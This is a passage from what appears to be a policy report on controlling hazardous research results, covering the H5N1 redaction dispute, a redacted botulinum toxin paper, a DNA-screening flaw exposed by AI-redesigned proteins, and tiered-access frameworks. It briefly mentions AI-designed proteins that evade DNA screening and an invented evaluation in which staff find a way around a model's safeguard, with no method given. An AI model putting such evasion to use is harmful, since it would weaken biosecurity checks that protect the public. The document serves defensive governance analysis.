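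Some leading researchers cooperated, including Ronald Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method. The NSA objected to few of the papers it saw, so review placed little burden on authors, especially those who sent the agency a copy at the same time as they sent copies to colleagues. But review could not keep much secret when a paper was already circulating.

The arrangement faded as the field grew. It offered authors little in return for their effort, and it had no influence over researchers abroad, who were soon holding their own conferences. A dispute in 1989 showed how weak such requests had become. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new encryption methods, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed, but a reviewer had already passed a copy to the computer activist John Gilmore, who posted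 it on the internet.

Voluntary review works better when very few people hold a result and all of them want to cooperate. This was the case in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government about their cryptographic discoveries. In the 1980s, by contrast, the NSA was dealing with an entire international field. It could not punish researchers who ignored it, and it often could not explain its objections without revealing more than the paper under review did.

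### Results that no guide foresaw

A written guide works well for information that specialists have already identified as dangerous. With one, different reviewers can reach the same decision about the same fact, and an author has something specific to challenge. Under the Los Alamos handbook, classifying a document too highly is also an error, which helps discourage reviewers from marking everything secret.

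Evidence on how accurately reviewers apply the guides is thin. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) describes an investigation into a Los Alamos employee who had been reviewing documents without the required training. An authorised reviewer checked all five documents and agreed with every decision. Many decisions may be easy for someone who knows the field, but five documents are too few to show this. By contrast, Jacobson (2015), in *Draft DOE IG Report Raises Problems With LANL Classification Officer*, reported that a trained classification officer at the same laboratory had misclassified six documents and disclosed sensitive information as a result, according to an apparent draft of an earlier inspection report. The error rate cannot be estimated without a random sample, and GAO, the audit office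 of the US Congress, once urged the department to choose documents for inspection more randomly.

The system also depends on a small number of experts. Inspections in 2017 and 2019 found too few staff in the Los Alamos Classification Office. Diana Hollis, who now heads the office, was about to retire in 2019 when she warned the laboratory's leaders that they were losing expertise faster than they could replace it. The office had enough people again by August 2021, after it began to recruit experienced scientists and engineers.

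New kinds of results are harder to review because a derivative classifier is not allowed to assign a level to information that no guide covers. A topic's absence from the guides doesn't mean that the information is unclassified. Under some guides, the laboratory has to protect certain new developments at the highest level and refer them to DOE headquarters. Ten officials in the department can make original classification decisions, but a single director makes almost all of them. Headquarters then sends out the decision as a short bulletin so that other reviewers don't have to ask the same question. This works when new kinds of results are rare. If AI systems produced dozens a week, the director's office would fall behind, delaying harmless papers as well as dangerous ones.

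Guides also tend to favour secrecy when it is unclear how something should be classified. If two equally relevant topics have different levels, the reviewer has to use the stricter one until someone resolves the conflict. The 2022 review recommended longer classification for 12 topics and shorter classification for none. DOE says declassification usually begins when someone who uses a guide challenges it, which is less likely with a new subject that few people understand.

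Los Alamos can release a paper in a designated unclassified subject area without review by its Classification Office. The office's analysts may therefore never see a paper that reports a hazardous discovery in one of those areas.

A more general test can help with results that nobody has listed. In 1945 the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, wrote rules for what to include in the Smyth Report, their public account of the work. According to *Security Classification of Information*, one condition was that a fact either had no real bearing on making bombs or was something that a team of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Another was that competent scientists already knew the fact or could work it out.

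Under these rules, a reviewer estimates how soon others would find the result, and can do so even when the discovery is only a day old. The estimate depends on the tools available. Fifteen scientists with many AI agents could discover far more in a year than the same team could have in 1945, and a reviewer who ignored better tools would keep results secret long after others could find them.

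## Removing details from a paper: the H5N1 influenza dispute of 2011–2012

In autumn 2011 two teams of virologists submitted papers on bird flu to leading journals. Neither team worked in a weapons laboratory, and no classification reviewer had checked their drafts. A US advisory board recommended publishing the findings but removing the details needed to repeat the work. Four months later the board withdrew that advice, and both papers appeared with their methods included.

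### Two papers reach the journals

The H5N1 influenza virus mainly infects birds and rarely passes from one person to another, but people who catch it often die. According to Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing?*, roughly 60% of the 602 human cases reported to the World Health Organization (WHO) as of spring 2012 were fatal. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily among humans, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid several researchers to investigate.

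Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately found that altered H5N1 viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a model for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. CRS's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 report for the US Congress, states that NIH did not know the results could be misused until the teams submitted them.

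The government turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that the US health department had set up in 2005. The board could only advise. It had reviewed sensitive papers before, including one on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus, and had never recommended leaving anything out.

On 12 October 2011 eight board members began receiving the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, as did two dozen advisers and non-voting members. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that they spent five and a half weeks on the papers. The reviewers thought the main finding, that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, was a valuable warning, but they feared that the details would help someone make such a virus and misuse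 it. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* adds that they also expected full publication to draw more laboratories into the work, making an accidental release more likely.

The board therefore recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and data that would let others repeat the experiments. Readers would still have learned that the experiment works, so the idea hazard would have remained. Two teams had already succeeded independently, using what the board called well-known techniques, and other strong groups might soon have done the same. Redaction would mainly have hindered people who could follow a published method but couldn't devise their own.

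The government announced the recommendation in December 2011. In its statement, reprinted in a National Academies timeline of the dispute, it promised influenza researchers and health officials a secure way to see the missing details. The editors of both journals agreed in principle to redact, on condition that the government kept this promise. Fouchier and Kawaoka reluctantly accepted too. In January 2012 they and other leading influenza researchers began a pause in this kind of work that was planned for 60 days but eventually lasted a year.

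### The virologists' case against redaction

Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that the greater danger was the virus already circulating in birds. If health officials knew which changes made it more transmissible, they could watch for those changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines sooner. Officials reading a redacted paper would learn that the danger was real but not which changes to look for.

In February 2012 the WHO convened 22 experts in Geneva, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay of a few months. The delay would give the WHO time to explain the research to the public and address safety concerns. The experts judged that the benefits of full publication outweighed the risks and that sharing the details only with selected people was impractical.

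Redaction could also have damaged the system for tracking influenza. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, an international agreement, countries that supply virus samples can expect to share in the benefits of research on them. A country that was refused the results of research on its samples might stop sending them. This risk was more specific than the general loss to science from secrecy, and the US board had given it little weight in its first decision.

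Most of the experts in Geneva were influenza researchers, who had an interest in being able to publish. Paul Keim, the US board's chair, who attended the meeting, was reportedly disappointed with the outcome. But Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University with no such interest in publication, also criticised redaction. He thought the government should never have funded the research, but saw little point in restricting the papers because many influenza researchers had already read them.

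### Why the board changed its advice

The US health department asked the board to meet again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and received a classified briefing from security officials. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

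NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One author had clarified that the virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority also thought the new field data made the findings more useful for surveillance, and that withholding the findings would harm international cooperation.

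The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse almost immediately, because the altered virus seemed as dangerous as the original. They also doubted the benefits, arguing that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and that officials who focused on the changes seen in the laboratory might miss different ones in nature.

The two sides read the same manuscript and disagreed about what it showed. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) later acknowledged that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments". Six of the 18 experts dissented after two days of evidence, so a different set of members could plausibly have decided differently.

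The board did not say how much each piece of new evidence mattered. Its choices had also narrowed since December. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told the US broadcaster NPR that officials had ruled out giving the details only to some people, citing legal and security obstacles. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), which carries the interview, reports that members seemed to be left with publishing everything or nothing. The board's later report says instead that officials were still looking for a way to share the details. On either account, no system for restricted sharing existed when the members voted. Some of the 12 members who voted to publish Fouchier's paper might have preferred that option, so their votes are weak evidence that the majority thought its details harmless.

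Michael Osterholm, an influenza epidemiologist on the board, criticised the meeting in a letter to NIH on 12 April. Richards notes in *Flu Review Criticized* that Osterholm had voted to publish one of the papers but objected to how the board had handled the review. His main charge was that NIH had chosen speakers and briefings that favoured publication. NIH replied by letter. The charge is hard to test because part of the evidence was classified. But NIH had funded both projects and managed the board, and an agency in that position should not choose the speakers, even if its staff act fairly.

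On 19 April the government accepted the board's advice. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) explained that the information had clear value for pandemic preparedness and had to reach the people who could use it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, almost seven months after the board began its review.

### Why nobody built a system for restricted sharing

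The main legal obstacle was export control. When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to limit who could read their papers, they lost the exemption for openly shared basic research, and the US and Dutch governments could treat sending a manuscript to a foreign colleague as an export. Even for the March meeting, international experts needed special licences from both governments to read the revised papers, and they had to hand back their paper copies.

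Redaction therefore made it harder to share the details privately, which was the journals' condition for accepting redaction. A sharing system for influenza researchers would have needed licences for many of its users, including foreign nationals working in the United States. A licence from one government would not have satisfied another's rules.

US policy offered no easy alternative. Under NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research, the government restricted a paper by classifying it. Tu argues that the board had invented a category between classified and open, with no settled rules for protecting the material or deciding who could see it. Classifying the papers at that stage would have achieved little. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes Ebright as saying, "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified."

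Freedom-of-information law could have caused trouble for any US agency that acted as steward. Anyone can request an agency's records, and the exemption for national security secrets protects only properly classified information. An agency holding unclassified details would have needed another legal ground for refusing. It is unclear how much this mattered in 2012, because the board referred to "legal issues" in its March findings without naming them.

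There were also practical problems, because somebody had to store the details, vet the people who wanted them and punish anyone who passed them on. Tu doubted that vetting would stop the most dangerous applicants, since anyone skilled enough to misuse the details could also claim a legitimate need for them. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, had spent decades working on anthrax in US government laboratories. This is a serious objection to relying on vetting alone, but sharing the details with a few hundred specialists would still have exposed them to far fewer people than publishing them in a journal.

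The CRS report concluded that the government might have overcome these problems with enough investment. It already kept other information under restricted access and vetted scientists who worked with certain dangerous pathogens. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland and colleagues had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and told the board that the government would need a sharing system, but none was created. When the need arose, Keim said that designing one was "not our job". In April 2012 John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, wrote to a member of Congress that the government had not needed such a system until then.

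The health department eventually decided that restricted sharing was infeasible for the two papers. The board urged the government to build a system quickly for future cases, and even the six dissenters supported this. *Science* backed an international system, but *Nature*'s editors announced that they would no longer consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers.

### The Dutch export licence

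Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which had not expected the American debate. According to slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, Dutch officials saw an export licence as the only tool they had. The health minister wrote to parliament on 7 March 2012 that Fouchier would need a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union (CIDRAP, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012).

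The Dutch government wanted to act before Fouchier sent the revised manuscript to *Science*, because once an American journal had it, the US Constitution would protect the journal's right to publish. Fouchier argued that basic research was exempt and at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for publishing without a licence. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April, so *Science* could publish the paper.

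Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to challenge the permit requirement on principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported that the judges reasoned that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons. The ruling implied that later Dutch papers of this kind would also need permits.

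An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in summer 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right to require a licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one, so the appeal judges saw no live dispute and thought the lower court should never have taken the case. The question remained open, as it had after the US government dropped its case against *The Progressive*. A scientist who wants a court to answer it may have to publish without a licence and risk prison.

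The licence system at least gave a clear answer from a body that could enforce it, which the US board could not do. But while it let officials approve or block a transfer, it offered no ready way to share the details with health officials worldwide without releasing them to everyone else.

### US oversight since 2012

Since 2012 the US government has concentrated on deciding which experiments to fund rather than what scientists may publish. Much of the argument has been about *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties.

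| Date | Measure | Research covered | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Funding agencies review their projects |
| September 2014 | Companion policy for institutions | The same kinds of experiment | Universities and other institutions review their own projects |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals | The government stops new funding |
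| 2017 | Rules that replaced the pause | Work expected to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens | The health department reviews proposals before funding |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | A wider list of agents, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Institutions and funding agencies |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Agencies suspend funding |
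| July 2026 | Replacement policy | Potentially any biological agent | A funding ban, with independent review of uncertain cases |

The government released the March 2012 policy the day before the board recommended publication. NIH then checked 785 projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and identified ten (about 1.3%) as dual-use research of concern. Seven of the ten used influenza viruses. For these projects, the funding agency had to agree on a plan to reduce the risks, which could cover how the researchers would communicate their results. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or end the funding.

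Ebright called the policy a "tremendous step forward" but noted that no one independent of the agencies would check their decisions. The CRS report warned that requiring security reviews before publication could recreate the export-control problem that had made restricted sharing of the H5N1 papers difficult.

The 2014 pause and the 2017 rules could stop an experiment that the earlier policy might have allowed with precautions. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

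The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It bars agencies from funding research that seeks or risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if the research could also have serious consequences for society, which can include an information hazard. A single independent body reviews work that might meet this definition and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern.

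The policy leaves publication largely to researchers and journals. It encourages journals to consider extra review for sensitive manuscripts, and a funded project's safety plan may require its researchers to warn a journal before they submit. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official summary, says the government does not intend to impede publication. The policy does not put anyone in charge of sharing redacted details or set up a system for doing so, so it does not meet the need the board called urgent in 2012.

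Scientists' reactions have been mixed. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, sees it as an attempt to discourage infectious-disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. This partly supports the complaint that the definition of dangerous research is too broad.

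Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspensions remain in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system is in place.

### Does review at submission come too late?

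Many people concluded from the dispute that the government should have acted before the teams wrote their papers. The board said that funders and institutions should identify dual-use problems early in the research. By the time it read the manuscripts, Fouchier had announced the results at a meeting in Malta, and other influenza researchers knew much of what the papers contained.

An earlier review would probably have flagged these two projects. NIH had funded the teams to find out what would make H5N1 more transmissible, so a reviewer could have seen from the proposals that success would produce a hazardous result. The agency could then have agreed with the researchers on who would see the details, and obtained any export licences in advance. Researchers who disliked the terms could have declined the money.

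Other hazardous results come as a surprise. In 2001 Australian scientists studying fertility for pest control accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. A reviewer reading their proposal would have had little reason to worry. The CRS report also warned that officials who check hundreds of harmless projects may come to expect the next one to be harmless too.

The best time to intervene in such surprises is when the researchers first see the result, because it is much easier to contain while it is still in one laboratory's notebooks. Under the 2026 policy, scientists must stop work immediately if it may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. This could help, but the scientists who report a result may lose their project, which gives them a reason to interpret the definition narrowly. The threat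 of losing federal funding for up to five years discourages this, as does the independent body's power to audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no such concern.

Review at submission still has the advantage of letting reviewers judge actual results instead of forecasts. In March 2012 the board relied partly on field data and clarifications from the authors that nobody could have supplied with the original proposals. Review at this stage is also the last chance to catch what earlier reviewers missed.

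The timing of the review was only part of what went wrong with the H5N1 papers. Many of the influenza researchers who had already read them were people a steward would have cleared, so their knowledge did not by itself make redaction pointless. The larger problem was that there was no steward and no lawful way to share the details across borders. An earlier review would have given the government more time to arrange both, but it had already let about five years pass after Steinbruner's warning without doing so. Redaction worked for some later papers, including one on a botulinum toxin and another on AI-assisted protein design.

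## Giving vetted researchers access to what the public paper leaves out

Redaction allowed the botulinum paper to be published, but other scientists could not check it without the missing details, which only the authors could supply. A later paper, on the screening of DNA orders, had a steward to give vetted researchers what the public version left out.

### A toxin that other laboratories could not test

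Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type, found in a sample from a baby with botulism. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, it was the first new type in 40 years, and no available antitoxin worked against it. The team therefore left out its genetic sequence, planning to publish it once there was an effective antitoxin. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors put such sequences in a public database.

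The journal's editors expected Arnon's team to share the strain and the data with reputable scientists. NPR (2014) found that other laboratories had been waiting for years. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. At a meeting in May 2012, officials from several agencies asked for the strain to test stockpiled treatments. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher at Hannover Medical School in Germany, asked for the sequence and said that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel thought even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients.

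Once the CDC had the strain, its scientists and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested it against the licensed antitoxin. CIDRAP reported in June 2015 that the antitoxin blocked the toxin completely in mice and in cell cultures. The supposed new type was a hybrid of two known ones. Susan Maslanka, who led the tests, suggested that the California team might have used an older, less potent antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

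Arnon's team was withholding the sequence until an antitoxin was available, unaware that one already existed. Outsiders could not discover the mistake without the strain or the sequence. Within a year of receiving the strain, the CDC had results reassuring enough for scientists at the Food and Drug Administration to publish the sequence, in December 2014. If the CDC had received the strain when it first asked, it might have corrected the mistake before the 2013 papers came out.

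It was also unclear who had decided on secrecy. An editorial in the journal said that a government committee had approved the papers. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that officials had neither read the manuscripts nor recommended withholding the sequence. Arnon had proposed withholding it, and the journal had agreed. He worried that someone would steal the sequence or request it under California's public records law, so his team deleted emails and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. The department later said that it rarely dealt with discoveries that affected national security and had chosen to proceed carefully. That is understandable, but a team in this position is badly placed to run a sharing scheme.

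Paul Keim, who had chaired the US advisory board during the H5N1 dispute, thought the journal was right to redact the paper. But he argued that the team could have shared the sequence confidentially, under signed agreements. Because it did not, other scientists had to sequence the genome again. Keim proposed that a third party without a conflict of interest handle such data, or that a sunset clause require its eventual release.

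Keim's two remedies address different problems. A third party that does not compete with the applicants has less reason to turn them away, but it could still withhold the material for decades. A sunset clause limits how long a mistaken restriction can last, but automatic release could have been dangerous if the toxin had really been untreatable. Requiring the third party to justify each renewal of the restriction in light of new evidence would avoid both risks. For this toxin, that evidence would have had to include tests by an independent laboratory.

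### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Companies that make DNA to order check orders for sequences that could be used to cause harm. In 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop at the University of Washington, researchers at Microsoft found that the screening software often missed dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to the workshop with their paper and advised them not to distribute it.

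The researchers treated the problem like a software flaw and repaired it before publishing. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They tested and improved the screening software, and delayed publication until the repairs were in wide use. The published study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), found that the updated software was much better at catching the redesigned sequences most likely to work like the originals. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

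In this case, the people who could fix the problem received the details first, whereas the officials who wanted to test treatments for the botulinum toxin had to wait more than two years. To decide what to tell everyone else, the researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted full publication so that others could reproduce the work, while some urged restraint. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the researchers' first submission because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it.

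The version that *Science* published in October 2025 came with a tiered access scheme. The steward is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. The process for a researcher who wants the restricted material is as follows:

1. The researcher gives IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
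3. The applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS provides data or code from the appropriate tier. The tiers run from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software.

IBBIS can lift the restrictions on the material when the risk subsides. Microsoft calls this declassification, although no government has classified the material. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation can take over. The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, an idea taken from a long-term study of AI at Stanford University. Microsoft believes the journal that published the paper was the first leading scientific journal to formally endorse tiered access to deal with an information hazard.

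IBBIS only partly meets Keim's standard of a third party without a conflict of interest, because Tessa Alexanian, the paper's second author, works there (Carter and Butchello, 2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*). IBBIS has little reason to obstruct competitors, since it is not a rival laboratory. But a scientist who suspected a mistake in the paper would have to ask an author's employer for the data. Microsoft's description also gives no date by which IBBIS must open the material or justify keeping it closed.

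There appear to be no public figures for how many researchers have requested or received access from IBBIS, so it is too early to call the scheme a success, except as a way to get a redacted paper published. Another scheme, under the European Union's Digital Services Act, has let researchers request internal data from large online platforms since October 2025. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported the following May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had yet obtained access. If IBBIS published its waiting times and its numbers of requests and refusals, outsiders could see whether it was doing better.

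### Four frameworks for sorting sensitive material

IBBIS designed its tiers around one study. Four frameworks from 2025 and 2026 offer more general rules, though they cover different things.

The think tank RAND wrote one for its own biosecurity research. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, ask researchers to fill in a form with their proposal, which typically takes less than 30 minutes. A longer form follows within eight weeks of the project's start, and the researchers repeat both at the end to catch surprises. They score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the two scores into one of four recommendations:

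- carry on without restriction
- publish without the hazardous details
- share the results only with selected people
- do not do the research

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences could go ahead, but its authors would leave the method and any sensitive data out of the publication. The grid is less reliable for rare catastrophes because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can get the same likelihood score, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. Atanda and colleagues recommend extra care in such cases. A review board can advise on difficult projects, but the organisation's leaders make the decision.

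Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, sort AI tools for biology into four risk levels. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level, but only identified users with a specific project that requires it may use a tool at the highest. The checks drop by one level for people who use a tool through an *API*, which lets them send requests to the developer's computers without receiving a copy of the tool. At the third level, for example, someone downloading a tool must prove their identity and give a reason, but an API user needs only a basic check of their contact details and affiliation. The developer can monitor API use and keep safeguards in place that a user could remove from a downloaded copy.

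*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes how to govern the data that developers use to train biological AI tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the proposal as complementary to NTI's framework. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest level contains the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to all scientists, not just those with government funding.

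The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues covers only newly created data. Jaime Yassif of NTI argues that trying to withdraw data already on the internet would probably fail and could harm public health, whereas most of the data for future models does not exist yet. AI models trained without data on certain viruses have done worse at related tasks, which is some evidence that controlling data would help. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models have managed with less specialised data, and that their proposed levels would need revision if this became common.

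The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers reports on whether AI models could help people cause biological harm, and puts each part of a report in one of three tiers. Tier 1 is public, Tier 2 is for trusted networks, and Tier 3 is for those who have to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer or a government agency. Information should move to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe.

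| Framework | What it sorts | Levels | Who can see the most sensitive material | Who applies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanda and colleagues | Findings of a research project | Four recommendations | Selected people who need to know | The organisation's leaders |
| Carter and Butchello | AI tools for biology | Four | Identified users with a suitable project or reason | The developer or a hosting platform |
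| Bloomfield and colleagues | New data on pathogens | Five | Approved researchers in a secure computing environment | Researchers, checked by oversight committees |
| Frontier Model Forum | Parts of an evaluation report | Three | The developer, evaluators and relevant agencies | Mainly the organisation that wrote the report |

### An invented report in the Forum's tiers

Suppose a company tests whether its AI model, which is already on sale, helps students plan laboratory work. Sixty biology students take part, and the half who use the model do somewhat better than the rest. During the test, the company's staff discover a way around one of the model's safeguards. Under the Forum's guidance, they might divide their report as follows.

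| Item | Tier | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| The research question | 1 | It gives context without revealing a method |
| The design, a controlled trial with 60 students | 1 | Readers need it to judge the result |
| The students' training and experience with AI | 1 | Readers can see whom the result applies to |
| One sample task, with the organism's name removed | 1 | It builds trust without giving useful help |
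| Average scores with and without the model | 1 | The company waits for a repair if the scores point to an exploitable weakness |
| The limits of a small sample | 1 | It discourages exaggerated conclusions |
| The model's name | 1 or 3 | The guidance conflicts |
| A full account of how someone might misuse the model | 2 | It stays mostly private if the possible harm is very large |
| Detailed analysis of which tasks the model helped with | 2 | Experts can check the interpretation |
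| How staff enhanced the model for the test | 2 | The company can still publish the hours spent |
| The complete set of unpublished tasks | 3 | Trusted networks may receive it in some cases |
| The way around the safeguard | 3 | Others may see it after a repair or a set time, such as 12 months |
| The data used to train the model for such tasks | 3 | The company can say publicly what it excluded |

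It is hard to decide whether the public paper should name the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends naming models that are already public, so that outside experts can help fix them, but advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. This model may fit both descriptions. The company could reasonably withhold the name until it has repaired the safeguard. Until then, readers would learn that some model helps students but not whether it is one they use.

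Most of the report is public, and a reader could understand what the company did and roughly what it found. To check the result, the reader would need access to Tier 2, which is open to government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and a few others. Unlike IBBIS, the Forum does not describe how a stranger could apply. The company would probably send the details to people it already knows, and a critic it does not know might never see them. The Forum also gives commercial confidentiality as one reason to keep training data private, so its tiers are not based only on hazard.

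The right tier also depends on the company's conclusion. If the company claimed that the model could not help with dangerous work, some of the experts the Forum consulted would want more of the evidence to be public. Readers would need that evidence to test a reassuring claim, and it would probably contain less that anyone could misuse.

### Who counts as a legitimate researcher?

For lower-risk tools, Carter and Butchello suggest an automatic check of an email address or phone number and proof of affiliation with a relevant institution or group. For riskier ones, a steward could ask for government identification and look for publications or conference talks. At the highest level, the steward could examine funding documents and contact a colleague who knows the project.

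These checks favour people at established universities. Several experts interviewed for the NTI report wanted flexible criteria for researchers at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person, not an automated system, to make the decision. Some company schemes vet organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for example, asks applicants about their organisation and how they plan to use its models. An independent researcher may have difficulty with such a form, even if the project is harmless.

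Better vetting would not have solved the botulinum problem, because nobody had a duty to consider Rummel's request. He worked at a medical school and studied the toxin, so he would probably have passed most of NTI's checks. Bloomfield and colleagues report that even official committees at NIH can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals that are difficult or impossible to appeal. They propose guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body, which would also suit IBBIS.

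Some scientists object to any registration. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council advised against restricting access to the genomes of dangerous microbes. Its chair, Stanley Falkow, told Russo in *NRC wants genome data unfettered* that science had more to gain from free exchange and that restrictions would shape all of science around worry about a few people. Registration can also deter honest users. One of NTI's interviewees said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

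Falkow's objection is persuasive for ordinary genomes but less so for large new datasets that could help AI models design more dangerous pathogens. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal in *Science*, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have such data but that nobody should post it where downloads are untraceable. She said there was no expert guidance on which data are risky. Without that guidance, officials may restrict too much. FABBS (2026), a federation of scientific societies for behavioural and brain research, criticised a draft NIH policy for applying rules based on national security threats to all types of data, and recommended tiers.

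### Access from other countries

An access scheme run by one government may exclude the scientists it most needs. Several of NTI's interviewees doubted whether foreign researchers would use a platform run by a US government body. An international steward such as IBBIS may win their trust more easily, but export controls, which helped defeat the plan to share the H5N1 details, still apply to it. In one of NTI's case studies, a small international organisation closely resembling IBBIS expected to pay legal fees, partly to deal with these controls.

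Unequal access also harms security. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges the argument that restrictions concentrate power and that broad access to capable AI systems could speed up the search for countermeasures. An API can reduce the inequality, because a laboratory with little money can use a large model without buying the computers to run it. API access helps people who want to use a tool more than those who want to check how it works.

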